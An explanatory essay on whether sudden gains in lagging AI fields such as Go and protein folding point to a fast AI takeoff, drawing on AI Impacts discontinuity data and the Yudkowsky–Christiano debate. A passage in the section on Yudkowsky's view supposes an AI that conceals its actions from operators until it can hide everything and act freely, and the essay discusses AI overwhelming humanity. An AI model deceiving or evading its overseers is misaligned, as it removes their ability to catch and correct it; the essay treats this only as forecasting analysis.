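# Do sudden catch-up gains in lagging AI domains point to a fast takeoff?

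## What catch-up jumps and takeoff speeds are

In forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about how long it will last. Governments and researchers could learn from their mistakes with weaker systems during a takeoff that lasted decades, but they would have to prepare in advance for one that lasted months. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so people argue from the closest things they have observed, including sudden gains in areas of AI that had lagged for years.

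The *general frontier* is the best performance that current AI methods achieve across the domains where people fully apply them. A *lagging domain* is a field where AI performs worse than methods already proven elsewhere would allow. A *catch-up jump* is a sudden gain in a lagging domain when someone brings in a method developed elsewhere. One happened in the board game Go in 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo combined game-tree search with deep neural networks, which had already succeeded at recognising images, and beat one of the world's best players. Another happened between 2018 and 2020, when DeepMind's AlphaFold improved protein structure prediction, the problem of working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence.

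A field is lagging if AI performs worse in it than available methods would allow, however well humans do. AI can therefore lag in a game it already plays better than any human. A field where AI performs very poorly is not lagging if no available method would do better.

Both cases come up in the best-known argument about takeoff, between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expects a sudden takeoff, while Christiano leans towards a gradual one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky's favourite comparisons include AlphaGo and AlphaFold, and Christiano prefers chess engines, which improved smoothly.

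### Sizing a jump in years

How sudden is sudden? The research group AI Impacts, which studies the history of technology for clues about AI, has a unit for it. A *discontinuity* is a departure from a past trend, sized by how many years of earlier progress it equals. If a record stood at x₀ in year t₀, had been improving at a rate of r per year, and reaches x₁ in year t₁, the size in years is

$$D = \frac{x_1 - x_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0)$$

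The example in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* starts from a record of 600 units that has been rising by two units a year. Five years later a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress, five years have really passed, and the discontinuity is 95 years. Where past growth was exponential, the same calculation runs on percentage growth instead of units. The group notes anything above ten years and calls anything above a hundred "large". It keeps the word "robust" for cases where a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the departure to be surprising. For comparison, the biggest step that AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points to in computer chess came in 2007 and was worth a little over five years. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI able to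 do the whole range of intellectual work that people do.)

Because the formula subtracts the years that actually passed, a field that stagnates for a century and then makes up exactly the missing ground scores zero. A catch-up jump counts only to the extent that it lands above the field's own old trend line. The formula also divides the gain by the old rate of progress, r, so a moderate improvement can produce an enormous figure in a field that had been progressing very slowly. A measure that rises from zero has no earlier trend, which would make every first invention an infinite discontinuity. AI Impacts excludes those cases.

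A discontinuity is always measured against an assumed trend, so its size also depends on the curve chosen for that trend. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace (2020) gives the example of the *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship that weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. She used British warships as a stand-in for ships in general. Measured against a straight-line or exponential trend in warship size, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time. But warship sizes had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards a vertical line, and against that curve the ship was 11 to 13 years ahead.

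### The Atlantic crossing of 1919

The clearest worked case of a jump produced by a method from elsewhere is the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic. Until the end of the First World War, ships were the fastest way across. *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes* reports that steamers needed more than ten days in the late 1830s and about six by the 1870s. Liners kept getting slightly faster, and by 1909 the record average speed was about 30 miles per hour. In June 1919 two British aviators, John Alcock and Arthur Brown, flew a modified bomber nonstop from Newfoundland to Ireland in around 16 hours, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts, using historical records that it did not verify, puts the flight at 106 knots and the discontinuity at 351 years.

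Aircraft gained speed and range together for 16 years before the Atlantic speed record reflected any of that progress, so they did not become four times faster in 1919. According to Grace, the Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, which liners matched six years later. If the Flyer could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a substantial discontinuity. Even this comparison is generous, since it sets an aeroplane's momentary maximum against a ship's average over thousands of miles. The first aeroplanes could not make the crossing, though, because they flew only a few hundred feet and a non-stop crossing takes a range of about 1,600 miles.

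AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers 1903 to 1976 and finds only one discontinuity of more than ten years, in 1956, so airspeed made no jump of that size in 1919. A few weeks before Alcock and Brown's flight, another crew crossed the Atlantic by air in stages. One hop covered more than half the ocean in about 15 hours, but the whole trip took over ten days, so it was no faster than a steamer.

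The mechanism needs two smooth curves and an entry threshold. Let s(t) be the speed of the best ship, v(t) the speed of the best aircraft and R(t) the aircraft's range. While R is below 1,600 miles, the record is s(t). When R reaches 1,600, the record becomes the larger of s and v. If v has been growing faster than s and has already overtaken it, the record jumps by the whole difference between them, even though s, v and R have all changed smoothly. The apparent size of the jump depends on how much faster the new technology was improving, how long the threshold kept it out, and how slowly the old record was moving. The slow growth of the old record mattered a great deal in 1919. Assuming linear progress, the published figures imply that liners had been gaining only about a fifth of a knot a year. If they had reached the same speed in 1909 but been gaining one knot a year, the same flight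 would have counted as a jump of about 70 years of progress instead of 351.

A jump of this kind can be foreseeable. Grace's example is the first intercontinental missile, tested in 1957. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must start fast to go far. To cross the Atlantic at its narrowest, it needs a speed of roughly 7,000 knots, many times that of any aeroplane then flying. Anyone who compared rocket speeds with aeroplane speeds could have predicted that the first missile to cross would break the speed record for crossings by a huge margin, even though past crossing records alone gave no warning of it.

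In AI, the crossing record corresponds to performance in a lagging domain, and the aeroplane to methods maturing elsewhere. It is harder to say what the threshold corresponds to. It may be technical, as range was, so that the method fails in the new field until computers are fast enough or data is plentiful enough. Or it may be that no capable team has tried yet. Both causes produce the same graph, but their implications differ, because a technical threshold can hold back a field full of well-funded researchers, while a field that no capable team has tried has been neglected.

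"Neglect" can be hard to judge, as the record for crossing the Atlantic shows. *Crowdedness* means how many people and how much money were already devoted to improving a measure of performance, and by that standard the record was crowded. Liners competed for an unofficial title, the Blue Riband, and a newspaper had offered a large cash prize for the flight. Competition among ships did not prevent a jump that came from outside shipping.

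### Takeoff and the output-doubling test

Definitions of a fast takeoff vary widely. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as a transition from human-level AI to superintelligence that takes minutes to days. In the book, a moderate takeoff takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. People also disagree about where human-level AI and superintelligence begin.

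*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines takeoff speed by the growth of world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. The four years must end before the one year begins. Otherwise, any year of doubling would fall within a four-year interval of doubling, and no takeoff could count as fast. World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. The test is therefore whether the world spends several years growing at around 19% before growth reaches 100%.

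Economic growth has mostly accelerated gradually. Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, generalised the test to any doubling in *n* years with no earlier doubling in 4*n* years, and found two apparent exceptions in estimates of world output. One was between 4,000 and 3,000 BC. The other was between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, coinciding with the beginning of agriculture, but it is less certain because the data are so sparse. A fast takeoff would be the first such event in about five thousand years.

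A "slow" takeoff in this sense is still very quick. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a toy economy in which AI substitutes perfectly for human labour and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from equalling human output to three times human output (1 + 1 = 2 becomes 1 + 3 = 4). Four years before that doubling starts, AI contributed almost nothing, so AI alone has nearly doubled total output over those four years. Ordinary human growth supplies the rest, and the takeoff counts as slow under the test. If AI output quadruples each year instead, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is half of human output. The economy has then grown by only about half over the previous four years, plus a little human growth, so the takeoff counts as fast. Neither growth curve contains a discontinuity.

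Economic output is an imperfect measure, because laws and habits can keep capable AI out of use. Yudkowsky thinks the world could end before self-driving cars are on sale to ordinary buyers, in which case there would be no warning in the growth statistics. Ajeya Cotra, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, prefers to ask how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, would happen in one calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of science. On the fast view she describes, AI improves itself for months while batteries and spacecraft hardly change, and then centuries of engineering progress happen within months or less. On the slow view, progress doesn't accelerate this way until factories and chip-making are automated too, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years.

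### Abrupt, fast and soon

Arguments about takeoff often conflate three properties that can occur separately. A change is *abrupt* if it breaks with the previous trend. It is *fast* if progress per year is high, whether or not it was high the year before. It is *soon* if the date is near. A discontinuity measures abruptness. Christiano's test is about speed, specifically whether moderately explosive growth lasts long enough to be noticed before extreme growth begins. Neither measures how soon a change will come.

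People most often overlook that a takeoff can be fast without being abrupt. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is dangerously steep to ski down even though no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away. The essay reviews a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and about one more year to become significantly superhuman, with no sudden jump along the way. Progress can also be abrupt without being fast. The transatlantic flight of 1919 was 351 years ahead of the previous trend, largely because shipping was slow, and crossing speeds did not keep quadrupling afterwards.

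The date when powerful AI arrives is also separate from the speed of takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case for an early arrival with a gradual transition, a combination that would make no sense if an early date implied a fast takeoff.

A steady process can also look abrupt to anyone who sees only its effects. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper about a benchmark, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the growth rate is the same. The two camps can therefore disagree about whether the same history was smooth, because Christiano's side tends to plot the underlying quantity while Yudkowsky's side tends to look at when the results began to matter.

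### When a jump is evidence

A jump in Go or protein folding is not a takeoff, and whether it tells anyone much about takeoff depends on a comparison. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable an observation is under one view than under another. Suppose someone gives a fast takeoff one chance in three, which happens to be roughly the figure Astral Codex Ten reports for Christiano. If a given jump was three times as probable in a world heading for a fast takeoff as in one heading for a slow takeoff, that person should move to 60%. If it was 1.2 times as probable, they should move to about 38%. If it was equally probable either way, they should not move at all, however spectacular the jump. (These ratios are only for illustration.)

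Showing that a jump fits the fast view is therefore not enough, because it may fit the slow view just as well. Christiano expects progress to be smooth in the things people are trying hard to improve and thinks it can be jerky in other things, so a leap in a field that few had worked on is about what he would predict. A leap in a field where many strong groups had been competing on the same measure would be harder for him to explain, so the ratio would be higher. AI Impacts applied this standard to AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program that learned several board games with one system. The group said it would raise its estimate of discontinuities around AGI if recent AI had produced at least one substantial discontinuity and the measure in question had already been a focus of effort. It had not checked whether either condition held.

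Two jumps by the same laboratory using related methods are not independent, so multiplying their likelihood ratios would count much of the same evidence twice. People also remember the fields that jumped and forget those where an imported method achieved little. AI Impacts argued similarly about AlphaZero that one discontinuity among many areas would not make another much more likely, and would give no particular reason to expect one at AGI.

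## The view that the jumps correct past neglect

In a written debate with Cotra and Yudkowsky in September 2021, Christiano attributed the jump in Go to past neglect. He said there had been "extremely little investment" in Go programs, so a company that did invest could make a lot of progress. More generally, the *neglect explanation* holds that jumps happen where people had spent little effort, and that they become rare as effort grows. On this view, a leap like AlphaGo's is a one-off correction, because the gap left by neglect can be closed only once.

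The economist Robin Hanson argued for gradual progress before Christiano did. Astral Codex Ten describes Christiano's 2018 essay as reviving some of Hanson's arguments and adding new ones. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts supplied the historical data. The researcher Carl Shulman joined the 2021 debate largely on Christiano's side.

### Christiano's two premises

When Christiano and Yudkowsky resumed the argument that November, Christiano summarised his position in two generalisations. The first is that when many people are working on a problem and making slow, steady progress, he is surprised to see giant jumps and doesn't expect most of the progress to come from them. The second is that if solving a problem is worth a lot of money, many people will usually be working on it. He offered both as descriptions of what typically happens, so a single exception would be evidence against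 them but wouldn't refute them.

The probability of a jump then depends on facts that people can go and check. How fast was the field already moving? How many people had worked on it, and were they aiming at the measure that jumped or at something nearby? How large was the new project, and what was it aiming at? Aim matters as much as headcount here. A thousand researchers who want a program to play many games tolerably well may leave plenty of room for ten who want it to play one game superbly. (Christiano and Yudkowsky fell out over exactly this in the case of EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from very little play.)

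The premise about money is the weaker of the two, because value attracts effort only when people can see it. Yudkowsky's example was machine translation. He guessed that perhaps 300 programmers worldwide were working on it, most of them applying existing techniques to another language or adding a small tweak to get a publication. Christiano thought it quite plausible that ten competent people could significantly outperform Google Translate, and said he would have to learn the economics of the business before he knew how surprised to be. But he argued that although people can overlook a domain that is about to become profitable, investors will put in more money on speculation when the stakes are higher.

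### Why more effort makes progress smoother

Progress is smoother in crowded fields partly because new methods get tried sooner. Suppose a method developed elsewhere pulls ahead of a field's own methods by one unit of performance a year. If nobody in the field tries it until ten years after it matched the field's own methods, the field jumps by ten units. If fifty groups are looking for anything that might help, someone tries it within six months and gains half a unit, and further gains of about the same size follow. The field ends up in the same place either way, but no single step is large when many groups are looking.

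Averaging smooths progress too. If a year's progress is the sum of *n* independent improvements, each with mean size μ and standard deviation σ, the variation in yearly progress relative to its average is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu\sqrt{n}}$$

If σ equals μ, yearly progress varies by about half of its average in a field that makes four improvements a year, and by about 5% in a field that makes 400. The formula is not reassuring if a few ideas are worth more than all the others combined, since one of them can dominate the average however many small improvements the field also makes. Shulman addressed this in a later instalment of the debate between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He made the empirical claim that across the technologies people have explored so far, including computer science, good ideas have not been so lumpy that the law of large numbers fails when thousands or millions of people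 contribute.

Christiano's other mechanism concerns new methods that replace old ones. A new approach usually starts out worse than the one it will replace and takes work to catch up. In a small field, nobody pays attention until it is ahead, so it seems to appear suddenly. In a big field, people notice it early and spend a significant fraction of what they spend on the old approach well before it overtakes. Christiano thinks this happened with solar power, digital computers, early cars and deep learning. Observers can therefore track the smooth progress of both approaches, usually with a good deal of data before the new one pulls ahead. He allows an exception for secret private projects, whose announced results look like a jump to outsiders even though insiders saw steady progress.

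The transatlantic flight of 1919 only partly fits this view. People could see aircraft overtaking ships in speed, but the crossing record still jumped once aircraft could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Early investment makes it easier to foresee that a new method will overtake an old one, but it removes the jump only if the new method can compete on the measure while it is still mediocre.

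Crowding may also be a result of smooth progress rather than its cause. Ordinary competent researchers can make progress in a field that offers many small, profitable improvements, so such a field will attract more people than one that offers only a few large improvements. Crowded fields would then tend to progress more smoothly even if adding people to a field that advances in large jumps did nothing to smooth its progress.

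### Innovations and industries

Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano were really disagreeing about whether AGI will be more like an innovation or more like a measure of performance across a whole industry. Christiano agreed. A few people can produce an innovation, and it may do something nothing did before. But Christiano argued that innovations seldom have big effects while they are new, because they start small and become industries as they scale up.

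Christiano's opponents often cite the Wright brothers' Flyer, which flew when earlier machines had not. Christiano replied that people had to make aeroplanes much better before they mattered, and that this is closely related to why so few people were working on them in 1903. Cotra added that a leap in height flown is unsurprising because few people were competing on it, whereas many were trying to reduce the cost of travelling a mile, which the Flyer didn't change. On her account of Christiano's view, AI has already had its equivalent of the Flyer in AlexNet, the neural network that made important progress in image recognition in 2012, and has been in the industrial phase since. As evidence, Christiano said that new ideas in deep learning increasingly help no more than a modest increase in model size would.

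Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for him, and he treats them as the outer limit of what is plausible. According to Grace, chemical explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful over about a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts the discontinuity at about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate.

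Christiano answered that the bomb didn't come from a neglected area, because the United States accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions and the Manhattan Project took a couple of per cent of the American total. He also argued that the first bombs were not a dramatically cheaper way to destroy things. He thought it took several more years and tens of billions of dollars more to reach that point. Shulman likewise dates the big gains in military power per dollar to the hydrogen bomb and the decade after 1945. AI Impacts found no clear improvement in cost-effectiveness when nuclear weapons arrived, though it calls its evidence weak.

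These answers defend the claim that progress per dollar is smooth. They are less useful for judging whether the world will get a warning, because a single aircraft could suddenly destroy a city, regardless of what the bomb had cost.

### How often past technologies have jumped

Grace reported on 37 technological trends in April 2020, though the figure is 38 in her summary and on AI Impacts' main page. Ten events clearly moved a measure more than 100 years ahead of its earlier trend, and another five moved one 10 to 100 years ahead. The ten include the *Great Eastern*, the 1919 flight and the bomb, as well as an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge and a superconductor found in 1987. Another 48 events departed from a trend by at least 10 years, but Grace did not find them remarkable because the trends were too irregular.

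AI Impacts searched for jumps and offered the public bounties for good suggestions, so its figures are a loose upper bound for technology in general. Even in this sample, only 32% of the trends contained a clear jump of more than a century's progress, and such jumps supplied 14% of all progress on average. That agrees with Christiano's claim that most progress does not come in jumps. The survey's two AI trends, chess ratings between 1984 and 2018 and image recognition around AlexNet, contained no jump of more than ten years' progress, though image recognition had only two years of earlier results to compare.

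The kind of measure made a large difference. AI Impacts separated "features", which are desirable but not the main purpose of the work, from measures of how well a product does its job. A ship's size is a feature, while the amount of cotton a person can clean in a day measures almost exactly what a cotton gin is for. The counts below include jumps from ragged trends.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Jumps of over ten years, per trend | Trends with a jump of over a century |
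|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 4.6 | 69% |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 1.0 | 38% |
| How well a product does its job | 6 | 0.3 | 0% |
| All others | 8 | 0.6 | 13% |

This is what we would expect from Christiano's 2018 essay. In a passage that he and Yudkowsky later argued over line by line, Christiano wrote that features nobody is optimising change rapidly all the time, and that AI progress should be smoother because its builders will be optimising for usefulness. The Paris Gun of 1918, for example, fired shells 25 miles up when the previous record was about one mile, but the German army wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and the altitude was a by-product. The first Atlantic telegraph cable delivered short messages far faster than a ship could, but it transmitted so slowly that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived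 sooner by ship.

Christiano explains the jump in intelligence from chimpanzees to humans in the same way. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans but do no science or engineering, so a small change in brains seems to have produced a huge change in ability. He argues that evolution selected both species for reproductive success, which changed gradually, and not for scientific or technological ability, which was a side effect.

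But the survey supports the neglect explanation only indirectly, because AI Impacts did not measure how much effort had gone into each trend. Grace lists as an open question whether trends jump less when more people work directly on them. Two measures of warship size also inflate the figure for product features. They contribute more than a dozen of the jumps, all of which disappear if one fits a hyperbola to the data.

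Two of Grace's other findings fit poorly with the idea of a one-off correction. She concluded that large jumps, though still not common, were more common than she had thought. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those 15, at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and rose by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace warns that this pattern was a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is often a sign that a field has begun to progress faster, and people should expect the faster progress to continue.

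Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a general Wikipedia list that was not compiled to find jumps. He judged that 19 had seen a discontinuity, 12 of them a big one, and that 13 more might have. The 24% with a big discontinuity is a higher base rate than one would guess from a survey whose 32% is only a ceiling. But he used a looser standard, working mostly from encyclopedia entries and his own judgement. He estimated that closer study would confirm about a third of the 12 as large and robust, or 8% of the whole list. AI Impacts had already studied eight of his technologies, nearly all of which he had marked as plausible big jumps, and had found a discontinuity in three.

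Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, doubted that bridges and telegraph cables have any bearing on AI. He argued that whether there is some undiscovered algorithm that reasons like a human scientist is a fact about the physical world, and bridges would be the same length either way. Cotra replied that the survey relies on only one similarity between bridges and AI, which is that people are trying hard to improve both. The survey is about how often people in that position find an idea that is far better than the existing state of the art.

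Her answer justifies using the data as a starting point, but the estimate can still change a lot from there. Sempere went from roughly 10% for an ordinary technology to about 30% for AI, though he admitted that he had no principled method for the adjustment. Shulman moved in the other direction. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, he said the AI Impacts data had made him more confident in his existing view that software has improved at a pace comparable to hardware, without gaining ten years at once, and more steadily still on measures that matter to big markets. Go is a borderline case, since Christiano's own best guess put DeepMind's programs about ten years ahead of trend.

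### Hanson's argument from breadth

Hanson's argument doesn't depend on neglect. He made it in 2017 in reply to Yudkowsky, who had cited AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without studying human games, as evidence for a sudden takeoff. Hanson agreed that an economy run by AI could grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world combined across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy.

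Hanson pointed out that computer science already had many simple and general tools that beat humans at particular tasks. Computers sort lists and fit statistical models far better than people do. AlphaGo Zero added another such tool, and its makers deserved praise for it. But programmers solve most real problems by combining many tools in complicated ways, and their main difficulty is managing the complexity. One more tool would let a team race ahead of the world only if it were the last one needed and a few simple tools were then enough for nearly every job in the economy. He thought a few tools would not be enough, but conceded that neither side could easily prove the other wrong.

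Hanson was writing before *foundation models*, large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A single foundation model can translate, write software and answer questions about medicine, so broad ability has turned out to need less complicated systems than he expected. His point about evidence holds up better. He expected people to find more simple tools. A leap in Go shows that a tool is powerful at Go, but we need separate evidence that it is powerful at everything else.

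### Why the jumps would not carry over

Christiano ranks fields by how crowded they are. Learning Atari games from little play is near the bottom, followed in increasing order by language modelling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modelling in 2021 and computer vision in 2021. He estimates that even language modelling in 2021 was a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the semiconductor industry. He expects anything close to *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, to be far more crowded than any of these fields. Surprises from outside the mainstream would still happen, but they would get milder as the stakes rose.

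Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether the whole position rests on the assumption that the research leading to world-changing AI will be in the mainstream rather than some obscure area. Christiano said that something like that was essential. He thought that if the winning method came within a factor of four of the best methods for tasks people care about, a great many people would already be excited about it and spending money on it, so it didn't have to be the most profitable method at every stage. The argument is weaker if someone can define a "field" narrowly enough to make any breakthrough look neglected in hindsight.

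Shulman nevertheless expects an *intelligence explosion*, a runaway acceleration in AI's abilities, within a year of broadly human-level AI. It would come from a *feedback loop*, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. He finds it improbable that a huge algorithmic leap would happen at the same moment, which he called a "separate, additional miracle".

Christiano is not fully confident either. In 2021 he gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff by his output-doubling test, and 10 to 20% to the more extreme worlds Yudkowsky expects, where growth stays ordinary until AI abruptly overwhelms humanity. He gave similar odds to several other strange futures, including one in which no explosive acceleration ever happens.

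The jumps in Go and protein folding are not the reason those odds are as high as they are. If neglect explains the jumps, they were about as likely to happen whether or not a fast takeoff is coming. On Christiano's premises, transformative AI will come from the most crowded field ever, where thousands of well-funded people will have already looked for every gain available from methods developed elsewhere. A leap in a field where few had looked therefore gives almost no reason to expect one in a field that crowded.

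## The view that the jumps show how abruptly capability can rise

Yudkowsky agrees that few people had worked on Go. He thinks the leap showed how fast a capability can rise once somebody has the right design, and he doubts that many people will be working on the approach that leads to AGI when somebody finds the right design for it. MIRI, the research institute where he works, summarises his position as a "hard takeoff" view. On this view, nobody yet knows how to build AGI, its arrival will probably surprise people, and it will then very quickly become able to save or destroy the world.

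Yudkowsky held this view long before AlphaGo. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he recalls that most of his case against Hanson in their 2008 debate was about self-improvement, meaning AI that gets better at making itself better. ("Foom" is his word for the runaway rise that would follow.) He had also put a lot of weight on the difference between chimpanzees and humans. He added the evidence from Go nine years later, said his argument hadn't needed it, and admitted that he would have lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's gains. The jump in Go therefore adds support to a view he already held, but he can't claim to have predicted it.

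### What Yudkowsky saw in AlphaGo Zero

The original AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and it first learned from games between human experts. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and started with only the rules. The network gave each possible move a probability, and a search through likely continuations improved those probabilities. Training then shifted the network towards the improved version, so the next search started from better guesses. After three days of playing itself, the program was superhuman. It ran on four of Google's specialised chips.

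Yudkowsky was most impressed by how little AlphaGo Zero needed. Hanson had doubted that "architecture", the basic design of a mind, matters much compared with accumulated knowledge of a subject. But DeepMind discarded all the knowledge that Go players had built up and passed down over centuries, and the program got stronger. Hanson also expected no laboratory to get far ahead of the rest, because fitting AI to a new domain would take many components from many specialised companies, but AlphaGo Zero needed hardly any. Yudkowsky thought that if nobody else could build it, the reason was Google's chips, DeepMind's skill in using ideas that were already public, or both.

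Within two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being so far ahead that DeepMind hardly bothered to compare them with human players. No AI improved its own design in the process, so Yudkowsky concluded that something like a foom can happen even without self-improvement.

One objection is that Go is a closed system, in which a program can produce all the experience it needs by playing itself. Yudkowsky answered that humans still needed centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. He said that anyone who thinks the real world holds too many hard-won facts for AI to absorb quickly should write that down as an assumption on which the world's survival depends. But a program can play far more games in three days than a person can in a lifetime, and nobody can run biology experiments or companies at that rate, so his answer doesn't settle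 the objection.

He also conceded that AlphaGo is far from a general intelligence. But if even a general AI would have to gain its abilities slowly, one domain at a time, then AlphaGo, which lacks humans' general ability, should have improved at Go more slowly than it did.

That argument counts against Hanson much more than against Christiano, who never claimed that a field's accumulated knowledge holds new methods back. Christiano expects a simple method to win quickly where few people have tried one, so a program like AlphaGo Zero is about as probable on his view as on Yudkowsky's.

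### Most of the technology, little of the effect

In September 2021, Yudkowsky responded section by section to Christiano's 2018 essay. Christiano had argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, and that the slightly worse one would transform the world almost as much. Yudkowsky accepted the first claim but rejected the second, arguing that a precursor might contain 19 of the 20 critical insights, or 95% of the technology, and still have far less than 95% of the ability or the effect.

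His example was AlphaGo. Very little of what went into it was new, if one counts everything down to the matrix multiplication and the chips, yet it broke the trend in Go. AlphaGo had plenty of technical precursors, but playing strength still didn't rise smoothly.

On this view, there can be a threshold both in turning technology into ability and in turning ability into effects on the world. Yudkowsky illustrated the first with an imagined AI system that doesn't work at all until its developers hear about one particular training technique. He illustrated the second with protein folding. The first AlphaFold foreshadowed AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was accurate enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape. A more worrying example is an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators. It would do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it, but once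 it could hide everything, it would be free to act. A gain of five percentage points in what it can hide would completely change its behaviour, and the operators would have had no smaller incident to learn from.

He added that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

Christiano replied that his claim was about what systems can do, and that he had no strong view about shares of technology. If some AI could reach superintelligence in a day, he argued, an AI built years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have got there first. He agreed that a single trick often takes an individual project from not working to working. He didn't expect this of the best system in a field, because the leading developers have already made the easy improvements. He also argued that if strange prototypes can jump straight to enormous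 power, some should already have jumped from worthless to enormously valuable as products. Yudkowsky said regulation and general sluggishness would stop most of that from showing up as income. Christiano observed that this removed most of the predictions that could have been used to compare their views.

AlphaGo is good evidence that small advances in technology can produce large gains in ability, but poor evidence that such gains have large effects on the world, since superhuman Go changed very little outside Go. The nuclear bomb is a better example of both.

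### Neglect as the normal state of affairs

Christiano treats the thin staffing of Go research as the reason not to generalise from it, but Yudkowsky thinks it was typical. Companies were spending billions on better software at the time, he said, and several small outfits were building game-playing programs for prestige, but no other team of about 15 people with a corporation's chips was trying to build anything like AlphaGo. The Wright brothers' budget was also tiny compared with what people spent on machines for travelling, he argued, and they succeeded because the thing worth investing in lay outside the part of the field that everyone was exploring. He thinks the most powerful AI could also come from a neglected line of research, with an odd prototype overtaking the rest of the field even after the world had put a trillion dollars into AI.

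Yudkowsky borrowed the term "secrets" from the investor Peter Thiel, who uses it for things that people could know but few do. Yudkowsky reads Christiano's essay as requiring a world without secrets about AGI, where everybody knows which path is profitable and invests in it as soon as it would pay. In a world that competent, he said, mRNA vaccine factories would have been ready before Covid-19.

He didn't claim to know that the path would be neglected. He could imagine AGI arriving during a gold rush, through thousands of small improvements, though he thought this fit the history he knew less well. Even then he expected somebody to be well ahead, as the chipmaker TSMC was in 2021 and Intel had been before it, despite rivals also investing billions.

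Christiano assumed that investment would build up over years, and said that a sudden jump would bring him closer to Yudkowsky's view. If investment went from $100 billion in the whole history of AI research to $1 trillion in a single year, the field would have had no time to use up its easy gains.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had a more general worry. He thought that if someone gives such a leap more than a 5% chance because nobody can use physics to rule it out, they seem obliged to give similar odds to countless startups that promise to revolutionise their industries. Thiel had backed many companies with grand plans for physical technology, and Karnofsky didn't think any had come close to achieving them.

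Bensinger defended Yudkowsky with a thought experiment. Suppose someone in 1800 learned that unknown physics would one day make possible a bomb that could destroy cities. Bensinger argued that they should reason about the physics, however roughly, to guess whether the bomb might destroy the whole Earth, and ignore the history of boats and buildings. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, thought they should start with an estimate of about 5% based on the history, then raise it on learning that the physics was entirely new. He saw no sign that general intelligence would differ from existing neural networks the way nuclear fission differs from gunpowder. If he is right, the thought experiment supports Christiano.

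We can't tell from Go how crowded AI development will be just before AGI. Yudkowsky would need an example of a small project overtaking a crowded part of AI to settle that, and in 2021 he briefly thought EfficientZero might be one.

### Chimpanzees, humans and cheetahs

Yudkowsky gives more weight to human evolution than to evidence from any machine. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "technology" but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. As Astral Codex Ten explains the argument, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase produced a somewhat cleverer monkey, but the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Developers might likewise make their models a hundred times bigger every few years, with modest results each time until one model conquers the world.

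Astral Codex Ten also applies the evolutionary timescale to AI research. Humans and chimpanzees diverged about seven million years ago, and complex animals appeared roughly 500 million years ago. AI research began in the mid-1950s, so the same fraction of its history is about one year. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double world output, and if human-level AI followed a year later, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test. The essay acknowledges that the comparison is forced, and there is no reason why AI research should keep to evolution's proportions.

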